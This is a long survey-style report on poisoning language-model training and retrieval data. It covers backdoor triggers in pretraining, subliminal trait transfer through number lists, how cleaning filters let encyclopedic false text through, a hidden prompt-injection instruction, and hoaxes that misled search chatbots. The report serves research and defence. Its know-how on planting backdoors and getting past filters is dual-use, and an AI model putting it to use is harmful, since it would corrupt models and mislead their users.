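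Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, or about half a million tokens, slightly more text than in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. The agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored even lower, at 0.8 per cent. The success rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero, so the backdoor had survived, but it was weak. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to backdoors that produce gibberish, a very simple reaction, and not to backdoors in general.

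Post-training removed much more of the effect in a study of planted preferences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in percentage points over a clean model when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned.

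| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

These documents looked like transcripts of a user talking to an assistant. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the poison look more like ordinary web text, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning. They used only three pairs of companies and 20 test questions for each, so the small differences in the larger models could be due to chance, but the drop from about 19 points to at most 3 is too large to be.

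Training on more clean text can also weaken a backdoor before post-training begins. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining without more poison, the trigger for German gradually worked less often. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they couldn't explain why. Poison that appears only early in training might therefore fade, but nobody can yet predict how fast.

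### Larger models

Larger models learn more from each example, so they might also learn more from poisoned ones. Several studies of fine-tuning support this. In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues found that about 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative, and that larger models were easier to poison. Dillon Bowen and colleagues came to the same conclusion in 2024. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises their study as showing that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

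Evidence from pretraining is mixed on whether larger models are easier to poison. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a confidential prompt, but saw no clear pattern for the other three attack goals. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. All three models had trained on the same amount of text and poison, so size is the likely cause.

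With 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned, the shift after pretraining grew from 3 points in Graf and colleagues' smallest model to 11 in their largest. The largest model had also trained on twenty times as much text, and therefore twenty times as much poison, so the bigger shift doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more vulnerable. After fine-tuning, the larger models kept less of the planted preference than the smaller ones did.

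This finding may be consistent with Hu and colleagues' results. Clean conversations rarely contain a planted trigger, so post-training on them has little chance to correct the model's reaction to it. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes directly, and a larger model may adapt more fully. Neither study tested this explanation, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was smaller than two of the three that Hu and colleagues used.

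### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

All the poisoned text described so far contains something a careful reader could object to, such as gibberish, a false claim or a suspicious command. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that text with nothing objectionable in it can also change a model, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In one experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, so a person reading the remaining data would see only numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on that data. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's more often than before.

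Later studies found the effect in other kinds of text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks, even though the researchers had used fixed rules and GPT-4.1 to search the data for references to the animal. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a trait can pass to a student through the scores a model gives the student's answers. They found this in only 17 of their 48 settings.

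Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a teacher model can pass on a preference through the numbers it writes. Telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations. That vector makes the teacher more likely to talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that starts with the same weights can imitate those numbers most easily by learning to add a similar vector, and then it talks about cats too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost no preference for cats.

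This explanation also accounts for the effect's main limit, that traits don't pass between different models. Another model represents the animal with a different vector, so the changes in the numbers don't teach it to like cats. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vectors to its activations, numbers written by Qwen became harder for OLMo to predict. Some traits don't pass between identical models either. The vectors for four of the 16 animals they tried, including frogs and giraffes, couldn't change Qwen's stated preferences, and students didn't learn to like those animals from numbers.

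The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text around the question. In one experiment, a student model gave wolves as its answer about 50 per cent of the time when it had the same instructions as in training, and 13 per cent of the time without them. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent.

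The title slightly overstates the case. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did transfer a trait while training all of a model's weights, although in most runs the trait disappeared as training continued.

Someone who publishes web pages would find these conditions nearly impossible to meet. A company that pretrains a new model starts from random weights, so the model isn't a copy of any teacher that a protester could use. The effect matters more to companies, which often train a model on the output of another model that began with the same weights.

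### Harmless facts with odd effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on true, harmless facts can change it in ways a reader of those facts would not expect. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a kind of bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), all now out of use. The model then behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A person checking the training data would find a list of old bird names and nothing false.

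The model had learned more than the old bird names. The training examples fit an assistant that belongs to an earlier century as well as they fit one that only uses old names for birds. The effect was much weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tried.

How far a trait spreads may be partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained five models to behave unsafely in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others, such as sport. For each pair of fields, the rate of unsafe behavior in the trained field predicted the rate in the other, and this relationship was similar across all five models. The paper studied advice that was itself unsafe, so the pattern may not hold for harmless facts.

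### When clean data make poison stronger

Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with the name Michael in front of each request for an old bird name. After training on 600 such examples, only 8.1 per cent of Qwen3's answers to later questions from Michael sounded like the nineteenth century. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which people with other names asked for bird names and received ones still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent and stayed low for everyone else. The language model that judged the answers was lenient, so these rates may be too high.

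They found the same thing with numbers. A teacher instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other people to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time. Training for as many steps on the German teacher's lists alone had no effect.

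The reason is similar to the one in the toy calculation about labelled falsehoods. If every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the examples don't show which of them goes with the trait. The model links the trait mostly to the lists, because they take up more of the text and so require a smaller change to the weights. That link has no effect in a conversation without lists. Training on ordinary lists as well teaches the model that the trait doesn't go with lists in general, so it links the trait to the name instead.

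Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula. With *n* poisoned and *m* clean examples, the student shows a fraction *L* of the teacher's trait when it meets the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*k* + *qm*))

*q* runs from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, if they differ only in lacking the trigger and the trait. The constants *k* and *c* stand for the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of *k* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, and still 0.03 with 100,000 unrelated ones. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match between 0.76 and the measured 72 per cent isn't independent support for it. The formula also doesn't explain why another model,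 Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean ones.

Clean data can also weaken poisoning. In an earlier study of subliminal learning that Clarke and colleagues cite, no trigger marked the poisoned examples, and the trait nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. The clean examples competed with the poison, as accurate pages about a museum compete with false ones. When a trigger marks the poison, clean examples don't contradict it and may help the model identify the trigger.

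These odd effects all come from fine-tuning, mostly on a few thousand to about a hundred thousand very similar examples. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, where old bird names already appear in old books alongside many other signs of their age. But their results make training data harder to check at any stage. If a company trains a small model on a suspicious batch of documents and sees no change, the same batch may still plant a backdoor once the company mixes it with clean documents of the same kind.

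## What data cleaning catches and misses

AI companies clean the web text they collect before training on it, so a poisoned or disguised page can change a model only if it gets through the cleaning. Most companies keep their methods secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, gives counts for the main cleaning steps.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
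| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one web document in 80 reached Olmo 3's final mix. Any particular text had a better chance than that, because most of the documents removed after the first step were copies of others. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) lists much the same steps for another model. None of the steps for Olmo 3's web text checks a page's claims against another source.

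### Extraction and simple rules

Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, so anything that scripts add later never reaches the extractor. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text adverts. But readers' comments are usually part of the saved code.

To estimate how many comments reach training data, Graf and colleagues took archived pages, replaced the real comments with short questions and answers, and put the pages through Olmo 3's cleaning steps. The planted text survived extraction on 72 per cent of the pages. Of those pages, 29 per cent passed the simple rules, 40 per cent of those that passed also passed the language checks, and 47 per cent of those then passed the quality classifier. In total, 5.5 per cent of the pages where the planted text survived extraction passed all three filters, compared with 7.2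 per cent for pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant.

A comment's survival depended mostly on the page around it. Having GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds to get them past the filters made no significant difference. One planted comment that passed every cleaning step said that gravity does not exist in Australia. Only 3.4 per cent of crawled pages had comments, so about 0.13 per cent of all pages could carry a planted comment into training. That share is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067 per cent.

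The simple rules remove documents that are too short, too long or too repetitive, or that contain too many symbols. A small classifier then estimates whether the text is in English. Graf and colleagues didn't test these steps on disguised text, but the rules suggest what would happen. If the museum stores its whole notice in codes with no standard meaning, the page contains no recognisable English and should fail. A single Cyrillic letter on a long page will hardly change the measurements. Fluent nonsense, satire and false claims consist of ordinary English words, so these rules will mostly let them through.

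### Copies and near-copies

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a common way to find duplicates, which they used to build FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens. They break each document into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of different sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences found in either. To avoid comparing every pair in full, a program gives each document 14 groups of eight numbers, calculated so that any one number matches between two documents with probability *s*. If all eight numbers match in at least one group, the program treats the documents as duplicates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

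Suppose two versions of a 300-word page about the museum differ in one word, "Mondays" or "Tuesdays". That word affects five of the 296 sequences, so *s* is about 0.97 and a match is almost certain. Penedo and colleagues then keep one copy at random, while Olmo 3's developers keep the most recent, so neither choice depends on which day is right.

ShieldFont changes far more of the text. If it replaces a quarter of the words, only about 24 per cent of the five-word sequences stay intact (0.75⁵). The similarity *s* between the original page and the treated one is then about 0.13, and the chance of a match is less than two in a million. A training set could therefore contain both versions.

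Removing duplicates hampers anyone who posts the same text thousands of times, but it does much less against thousands of differently worded pages that make the same false claim. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each of their 96 crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear in their data many times. They had tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but in a 2013 crawl, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed.

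### How a quality classifier scores a page

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. To build the classifier, Penedo and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They instructed it to give a point for basic information on an educational topic and further points for being suitable for school use, coherent, clearly written and free of distractions, but no points for being true.

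Llama was too slow to score all of FineWeb, so the researchers trained a faster classifier to predict its scores. An existing model with about 110 million parameters turns each page into a vector **e**, and the predicted score is **w**·**e** + *b*, with **w** and *b* fitted to 410,000 of Llama's scores. The researchers round the result and keep pages that score at least 3. On the other 50,000 pages that Llama had scored, the classifier's F1 score was 82 per cent. F1 here combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had given at least 3 with the share of pages Llama had given at least 3 that the classifier accepted, so it measures only agreement with Llama.

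The filter made models better at the kind of material it selected for. In a comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 per cent. It also raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles, from 46 to 57 per cent.

Much of this gain came from the choice of subjects. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, then picked pages at random in the same proportions as FineWeb-Edu. Matching those proportions alone reproduced 84 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain on nine tests. Doing the same for DCLM's filter, which is also widely used, reproduced only 35 per cent of its gain. DCLM's filter selects pages that resemble a reference set, mostly conversations with GPT-4, and keeps many more comment sections, entertainment pages and creative writing than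 FineWeb-Edu's does.

Quality filters can disagree, so a page that one company discards may enter another company's training data. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared a FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DCLM's on the same crawl. Only 368 websites were in the top 1,000 for both.

ShieldFont reports that its fluent nonsense is mostly rejected by FineWeb-Edu's filter. The effect on satire and false claims has to be inferred. An Onion story probably scores low with FineWeb-Edu's filter, because it would be little use in a classroom, and has a better chance with DCLM's. A false statement in a tidy encyclopedia article should score well with both. The museum's true opening hours may be filtered out, because FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of pages about places and travel than FineWeb does.

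### Style and truth

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested how much writing style affects these scores. A language model rewrote 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. According to the abstract, about 7 per cent of pages went from rejected to accepted. The detailed results give 6 per cent for FineWeb-Edu, and 5 and just over 7 per cent for two similar classifiers.

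One of the pages, a chatty review of a cup of chocolate and rose tea, scored 0.52. A rewritten version with the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" scored 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score.

If the rewriting model followed its instructions, it didn't change how true the pages were, so the change in style must have reversed the decisions. That is partly what Penedo and colleagues asked for, since their instructions reward clear and coherent writing. The experiment shows that passing is very weak evidence that a page is true, and that someone who wants a false claim in training data has a better chance if they write it like an encyclopedia entry. It doesn't show that false pages pass more often than true ones.

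The classifier's scores seem to be too high partly because it imitates those of Llama, a language model. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that classifiers of this general kind favour text that is least like the ordinary web, even among the good examples they learned from. A high score therefore reflects a page's difference from ordinary web text more than its quality.

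A filter that works line by line could remove a spam comment and keep the article above it. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label each line of 20,000 documents, then trained a smaller classifier to do the same for 10 billion tokens. Small models trained on the cleaned text did better on a test of everyday common sense and reached their targets sooner, even with up to 25 per cent less data. Such a filter would probably still keep a well-written false sentence, because the labels describe kinds of low-quality text, not factual errors.

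### Repeating and rewriting

Developers also decide how often a model trains on each page. Olmo 3's developers sort pages by topic, rank each topic's pages by quality score, and repeat the best ones. In their example, they drop the bottom 40 per cent and use the top 5 per cent seven times.

Repetition can change which claim a model learns. If four plain pages give the museum's closing day as Tuesday and one encyclopedic page gives it as Monday, the earlier formula *f*/(*f* + *t*) puts the probability of "Mondays" at 1/5. If the encyclopedic page counts seven times and the others once, the probability rises to 7/11, or 0.64.

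Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text, using GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph. Random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, but fluent claims that one company was better than another survived in 65 per cent. When a backdoor paired a rare trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70 per cent of documents but the trigger in only 6.7 per cent, so most of these backdoors would fail. Rewriting therefore defends well against odd characters and artificial triggers but poorly against false statements. It also makes the surviving statements sound more authoritative.

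### Removing a known topic

A safety filter removes text because of its content, regardless of how well it is written. The filters for *Dolma* (2024), an earlier Allen Institute training set, target toxic language and personal information, so they might catch an obscene joke but miss a lie written in polite language.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *Deep Ignorance*, that filtering can keep particular knowledge out of a model. They wanted an open model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, so they had Llama 3.3 list key terms from 24,453 relevant papers. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter.

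The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topic when the prompt listed no answer choices. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, they did worse on the topic than the unfiltered model. The paper reports no loss in unrelated abilities, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, mentions a slight drop on MMLU with the stronger filter. A gentler version of the filter sent flagged documents from the last part of training to a small classifier for a second check. This used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

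The filtered models could still answer questions about the topic if the prompt contained the relevant passage, so this kind of filter doesn't protect a system that retrieves web pages. O'Brien and colleagues also note that in other studies, filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

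O'Brien and colleagues also tried to poison their own models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results near the end of pretraining, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge of biology further. This barely helped, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues think that the documents still familiarised the models with the subject, and that the falsehoods, written separately for each paper, were too inconsistent to instil a particular false belief. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that false documents work best when they agree with one another. The result also shows that false text can fail to do damage even when the people adding it control the whole training run.

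### Looking for an unknown falsehood

O'Brien and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove. Their topic has its own vocabulary, so a list of words could find most of it, and they could accept losing harmless biology papers along with the dangerous ones. They could also use an existing test to check whether the filter had worked.

A company looking for an unknown falsehood has none of these advantages. "The museum is closed on Mondays" uses the same words whether it is true or false, and removing every page about the museum's opening hours would also remove the right answer. A language model can easily reject the claim about gravity in Australia, but it has no basis for judging the museum's closing day. The company also can't write test questions about a falsehood it hasn't thought of.

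Detectors can instead look for unusual text, but well-made poison may not look unusual. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones from a set of maths problems. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the same subject. The paper tested three methods of detecting unusual text, set to flag about 2 per cent of the examples, and a language model that judged each example on quality and safety. Most of these filters caught no poisoned examples, while flagging 2 per cent at random would have caught about two. The test used fine-tuning data, which is much more uniform than the web. Unusual text should be even harder to define among billions of varied pages.

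These results don't apply to all poison. An ordinary quality filter would probably remove many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues planted.

### Knowing where the text came from

Even if nobody can tell from a page whether it is false, a company can ask who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter the contents of some well-known web datasets at low cost. This was partly because some datasets listed web addresses without storing copies of the files, so whoever later controlled an address controlled what people downloaded from it.

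A publisher of such a list can add a hash for each file, a short code that is practically certain to change if the file does. Anyone who downloads a file can recalculate the code and discard the file if the codes differ. This detects changes made after the publisher compiled the list, but it doesn't show whether the original was true. It also causes legitimate updates, such as a museum's new opening hours, to be discarded.

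Graf and colleagues suggest further checks for pages that many people can edit. Extractors could separate comments from articles, filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and companies could compare copies of a page saved at different times and treat new comments with more suspicion. The researchers haven't measured how well these checks work.

Licensing text from a known publisher avoids most anonymous tampering, and the publisher can usually say which articles are satire. But licensed text can still contain honest mistakes, and it can't match the variety of the open web.

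Developers also train models on synthetic text, meaning text written by language models. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens in a shorter training stage after the main one, and about 57 per cent came from sources they label synthetic. But synthetic text is often based on web text. Nearly 6 billion of the tokens were quiz questions that GPT-4o mini had made from Reddit posts and their replies. The developers chose academic forums, which should contain fewer jokes, but a false answer that remained after the rewriting would look like part of an exam question.

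When a model produces a false answer, its developer may want to find the training documents that contributed to it. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much the answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. *Organize the Web* cites a 2024 study by Ruis and colleagues that used influence functions to find the pretraining documents behind a model's factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning.

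Tracing is easier with retrieval, because the system has only a few pages to check. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that finds the words that most influence a model's answer. If the same words recur across the retrieved pages, the method flags the pages as poisoned before the model answers. But unpoisoned pages about the museum would also name the same day, so agreement doesn't prove poisoning.

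All tracing depends on knowing what the model trained on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data. They could filter the data before training and search the record later if the model behaved strangely. The note's author suspects that leading companies don't yet keep such records. The note is mainly about attackers who want a powerful AI system to serve them secretly.

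### The cost of false alarms

A company that only wants to discard poisoned text can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents included 250 poisoned ones, and a detector caught them all but also flagged one clean document in a thousand. Discarding everything flagged would remove about 3 million clean documents, or 0.1 per cent of the data. Finding out who was responsible for the poisoning would be much harder, because an investigator would have to look through 12,600 clean documents for each poisoned one.

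EleutherAI's researchers removed nearly a tenth of the training data and saw little change in most test scores. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But those tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense, so the scores would barely change if filtering removed a dialect or poetry.

Filters also wrongly remove some kinds of writing more often than others. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work finding that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. Penedo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse than those trained on plain FineWeb at predicting both tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so the filter had reduced the coverage of both.

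Data cleaning can remove poetry at several steps. One FineWeb rule discards any document in which at least 67 per cent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, and another discards documents in which very few lines end with punctuation. A page containing only haiku would break the first rule and perhaps the second. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give the example of a blog post that contained a haiku and invited readers to reply with their own. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored it −0.04, below the scale's intended minimum of zero. Rewriting the post in Wikipedia's style raised the score to 1.79, still too low to pass.

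Companies can reduce this loss by comparing each page only with others on the same topic and in the same format. When *Organize the Web* applied the filters this way, average test scores rose by two points for FineWeb-Edu and one for DCLM's filter. The filter then ranks a poem against other poems instead of physics lessons. However, it still ranks a history page in dialect against history pages in standard English, and will probably place it below one that gives the wrong date in the style of an encyclopedia.

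## Protest poisoning by writers, programmers and forum users

Some people who object to AI have tried to spoil the text that companies train on, but most opposition takes other forms. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. In the communities that support, oppose or debate AI, more than half of the actions targeted web crawling or pretraining data, mainly through disguised pictures. Only 4.6 per cent of all actions involved data poisoning. The share on Reddit as a whole may be higher, because the 25 communities didn't include r/poisonai, a large group about poisoning. People who posted about actions against AI were less likely to post abuse than others in the same community.

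### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, offers website owners links to a practically endless supply of faulty training data. Owners hide the links in their pages so that crawlers collect the data but visitors don't see it. On the project's website, its members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people involved work for major US AI companies, but gives no other source for this.

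Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of the code by hand and found invented facts, misused commands or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of the documents. They also ran the code through the public cleaning steps for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs. The code passed 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary GitHub code, because these steps check a file's format and not whether the program works.

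Some protest text has also reached public archives. In Common Crawl, Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three web addresses that hosted a poisoning service or a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. One page from Nepenthes, a tarpit that was released in January 2025, is in FineWeb.

These findings show that protesters can get text into training data, but only in tiny amounts. One page of maze text can't have a measurable effect on a model trained on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment, but the 250 all taught the same reaction to one trigger, while documents with unrelated mistakes don't reinforce one another. Faulty code is also diluted by far more working code. Companies often train coding models further by rewarding programs that pass tests, which should correct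 some of what the models learned from bad examples.

### Nonsense copies and hidden instructions

A few bloggers publish a second, scrambled version of their articles for crawlers. *Poisoning Well*, a post by a web design writer, describes pages full of sentences like "It is properly mysterious, and you do not need to visit about it." Search engines that follow the usual rules ignore these pages, and human visitors can see from the links that the text is nonsense.

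The blogger isn't sure this works, or what kind of text would do the most damage. Crawlers can still take the real article, so the copy adds nonsense to the training data without keeping the article out. The nonsense would also have to pass quality filters, which usually rejected even ShieldFont's more careful word swaps.

*Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, another blog post, describes adding a hidden instruction that tells AI systems to do a long, pointless task. This is prompt injection, and it would mostly affect systems that read the page to answer a question. The writer expects companies to have safeguards against it and calls the effort "a drop in the bucket".

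### Stack Overflow

In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced that it would supply its users' posts to OpenAI. Some users deleted their most popular answers or replaced them with protest messages. The site restored the answers and suspended some of their accounts.

Crawlers and human visitors saw the same messages, and both could read them correctly. A model trained on such a message would learn that somebody objected to the deal, which is true. The protest was therefore closer to a data strike than to poisoning. In a data strike, people withhold their contributions to gain influence over a company. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists data strikes and coordinated changes to data as two ways to use this influence. The protest came too late to withhold the old answers, because Stack Overflow had been publishing copies of its archive for years.

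### How the hot-dog hoax worked

Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax, though not a protest, shows how a false page can reach a chatbot's users within a day. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, his page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at an invented championship. When someone asked which technology journalists could eat the most, the system searched the web. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so there was little else to find, and the title of Germain's page closely matched the question. The model then read the page without any other source to contradict it. Gemini repeated the text almost word for word and ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

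Corrections spread the same way as the hoax, through web pages. After Germain's BBC article and other pages about the hoax had appeared, Gizmodo asked Google and ChatGPT again. Google now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When pressed, ChatGPT attributed the claim to a misleading or humorous source and linked to several of the new pages. The companies may also have corrected the answers manually.

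Germain tried the same thing with a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. A Scientific American host searched for the subject while interviewing him, and Google's AI answer named the officers he had invented. Germain also found companies using the method on subjects such as health and personal finance. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) mentions another joke that Google repeated in February, about a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

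### The president and the rabies joke

The best-known success of a protest group also came through retrieval. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai had been posting that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies and had bitten the president.

The Reddit group r/poisonai started in January 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that it had 46,000 followers in August. The article calls the group r/poison, but Reddit's statement in the same article and other reports use r/poisonai. Its members post absurd claims as if they were news, such as the headline "FDA rules vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup", quoted in Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

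According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the false answer cited an unrelated ABC News report and an article on a site called WKNA49 that presented the rabies story as news. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist writes its answers from pages it finds on the web. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models the company uses, most of them small and cheap. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025, ten months before the story. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature and corrected the answer.

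People could easily tell that the original posts were jokes. One gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. Reddit took no action against the group because "it is clearly satire". The rabies story is therefore the closest any of these campaigns has come to misleading a machine with text that people understand. But the system relied on WKNA49's version, which had fewer signs of a joke, and stronger models might have noticed the remaining signs.

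### Who gets which text

| Case | Do people and machines get the same text? | How people take the text | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | No | Visitors don't see it | Some protest text in Common Crawl, no known effect on a model |
| Nonsense copies | No | As nonsense | None reported |
| Stack Overflow protest | Yes | As a protest | No known effect on a model |
| Rabies story | Yes | As a joke | A false answer through retrieval |
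| Hot-dog hoax | Yes | Possibly as true | False answers through retrieval |

Only the rabies story both misled a machine and stayed clear to most people. Text that does both is hard to write, and a protester who can send crawlers to a separate page doesn't need it. ShieldFont keeps its text readable but is better at keeping work out of training than at damaging models.

Nobody has shown that a protest campaign harmed a released model through training. Such harm could have gone unnoticed, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the protest text and compare the two versions.

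### Size and coordination

In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues worked out how a group of users can steer a model by agreeing to change their data. They called this algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) describes the basic set-up, in which a company trains a model on data from all its users, and a group that makes up a share α of them edits its data according to an agreed rule.

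Suppose the users of a job platform add a mark to their CVs and list the same skill, so that the platform's model will link the mark to the skill. If a share ξ of everyone else's CVs has the same mark but lists another skill, a model that matches its training data gives the group's skill a probability of

α / (α + (1 − α)ξ)

when it sees the mark. If nobody else uses the mark, ξ is zero and the probability is 1 for a group of any size. With 500 members among 100,000 users, the probability is about 0.83 if one in a thousand other CVs has the mark, and 0.09 if one in twenty does. Hardt and colleagues tested this kind of strategy with a language model trained on tens of thousands of freelancers' CVs, and very small groups had a strong influence.

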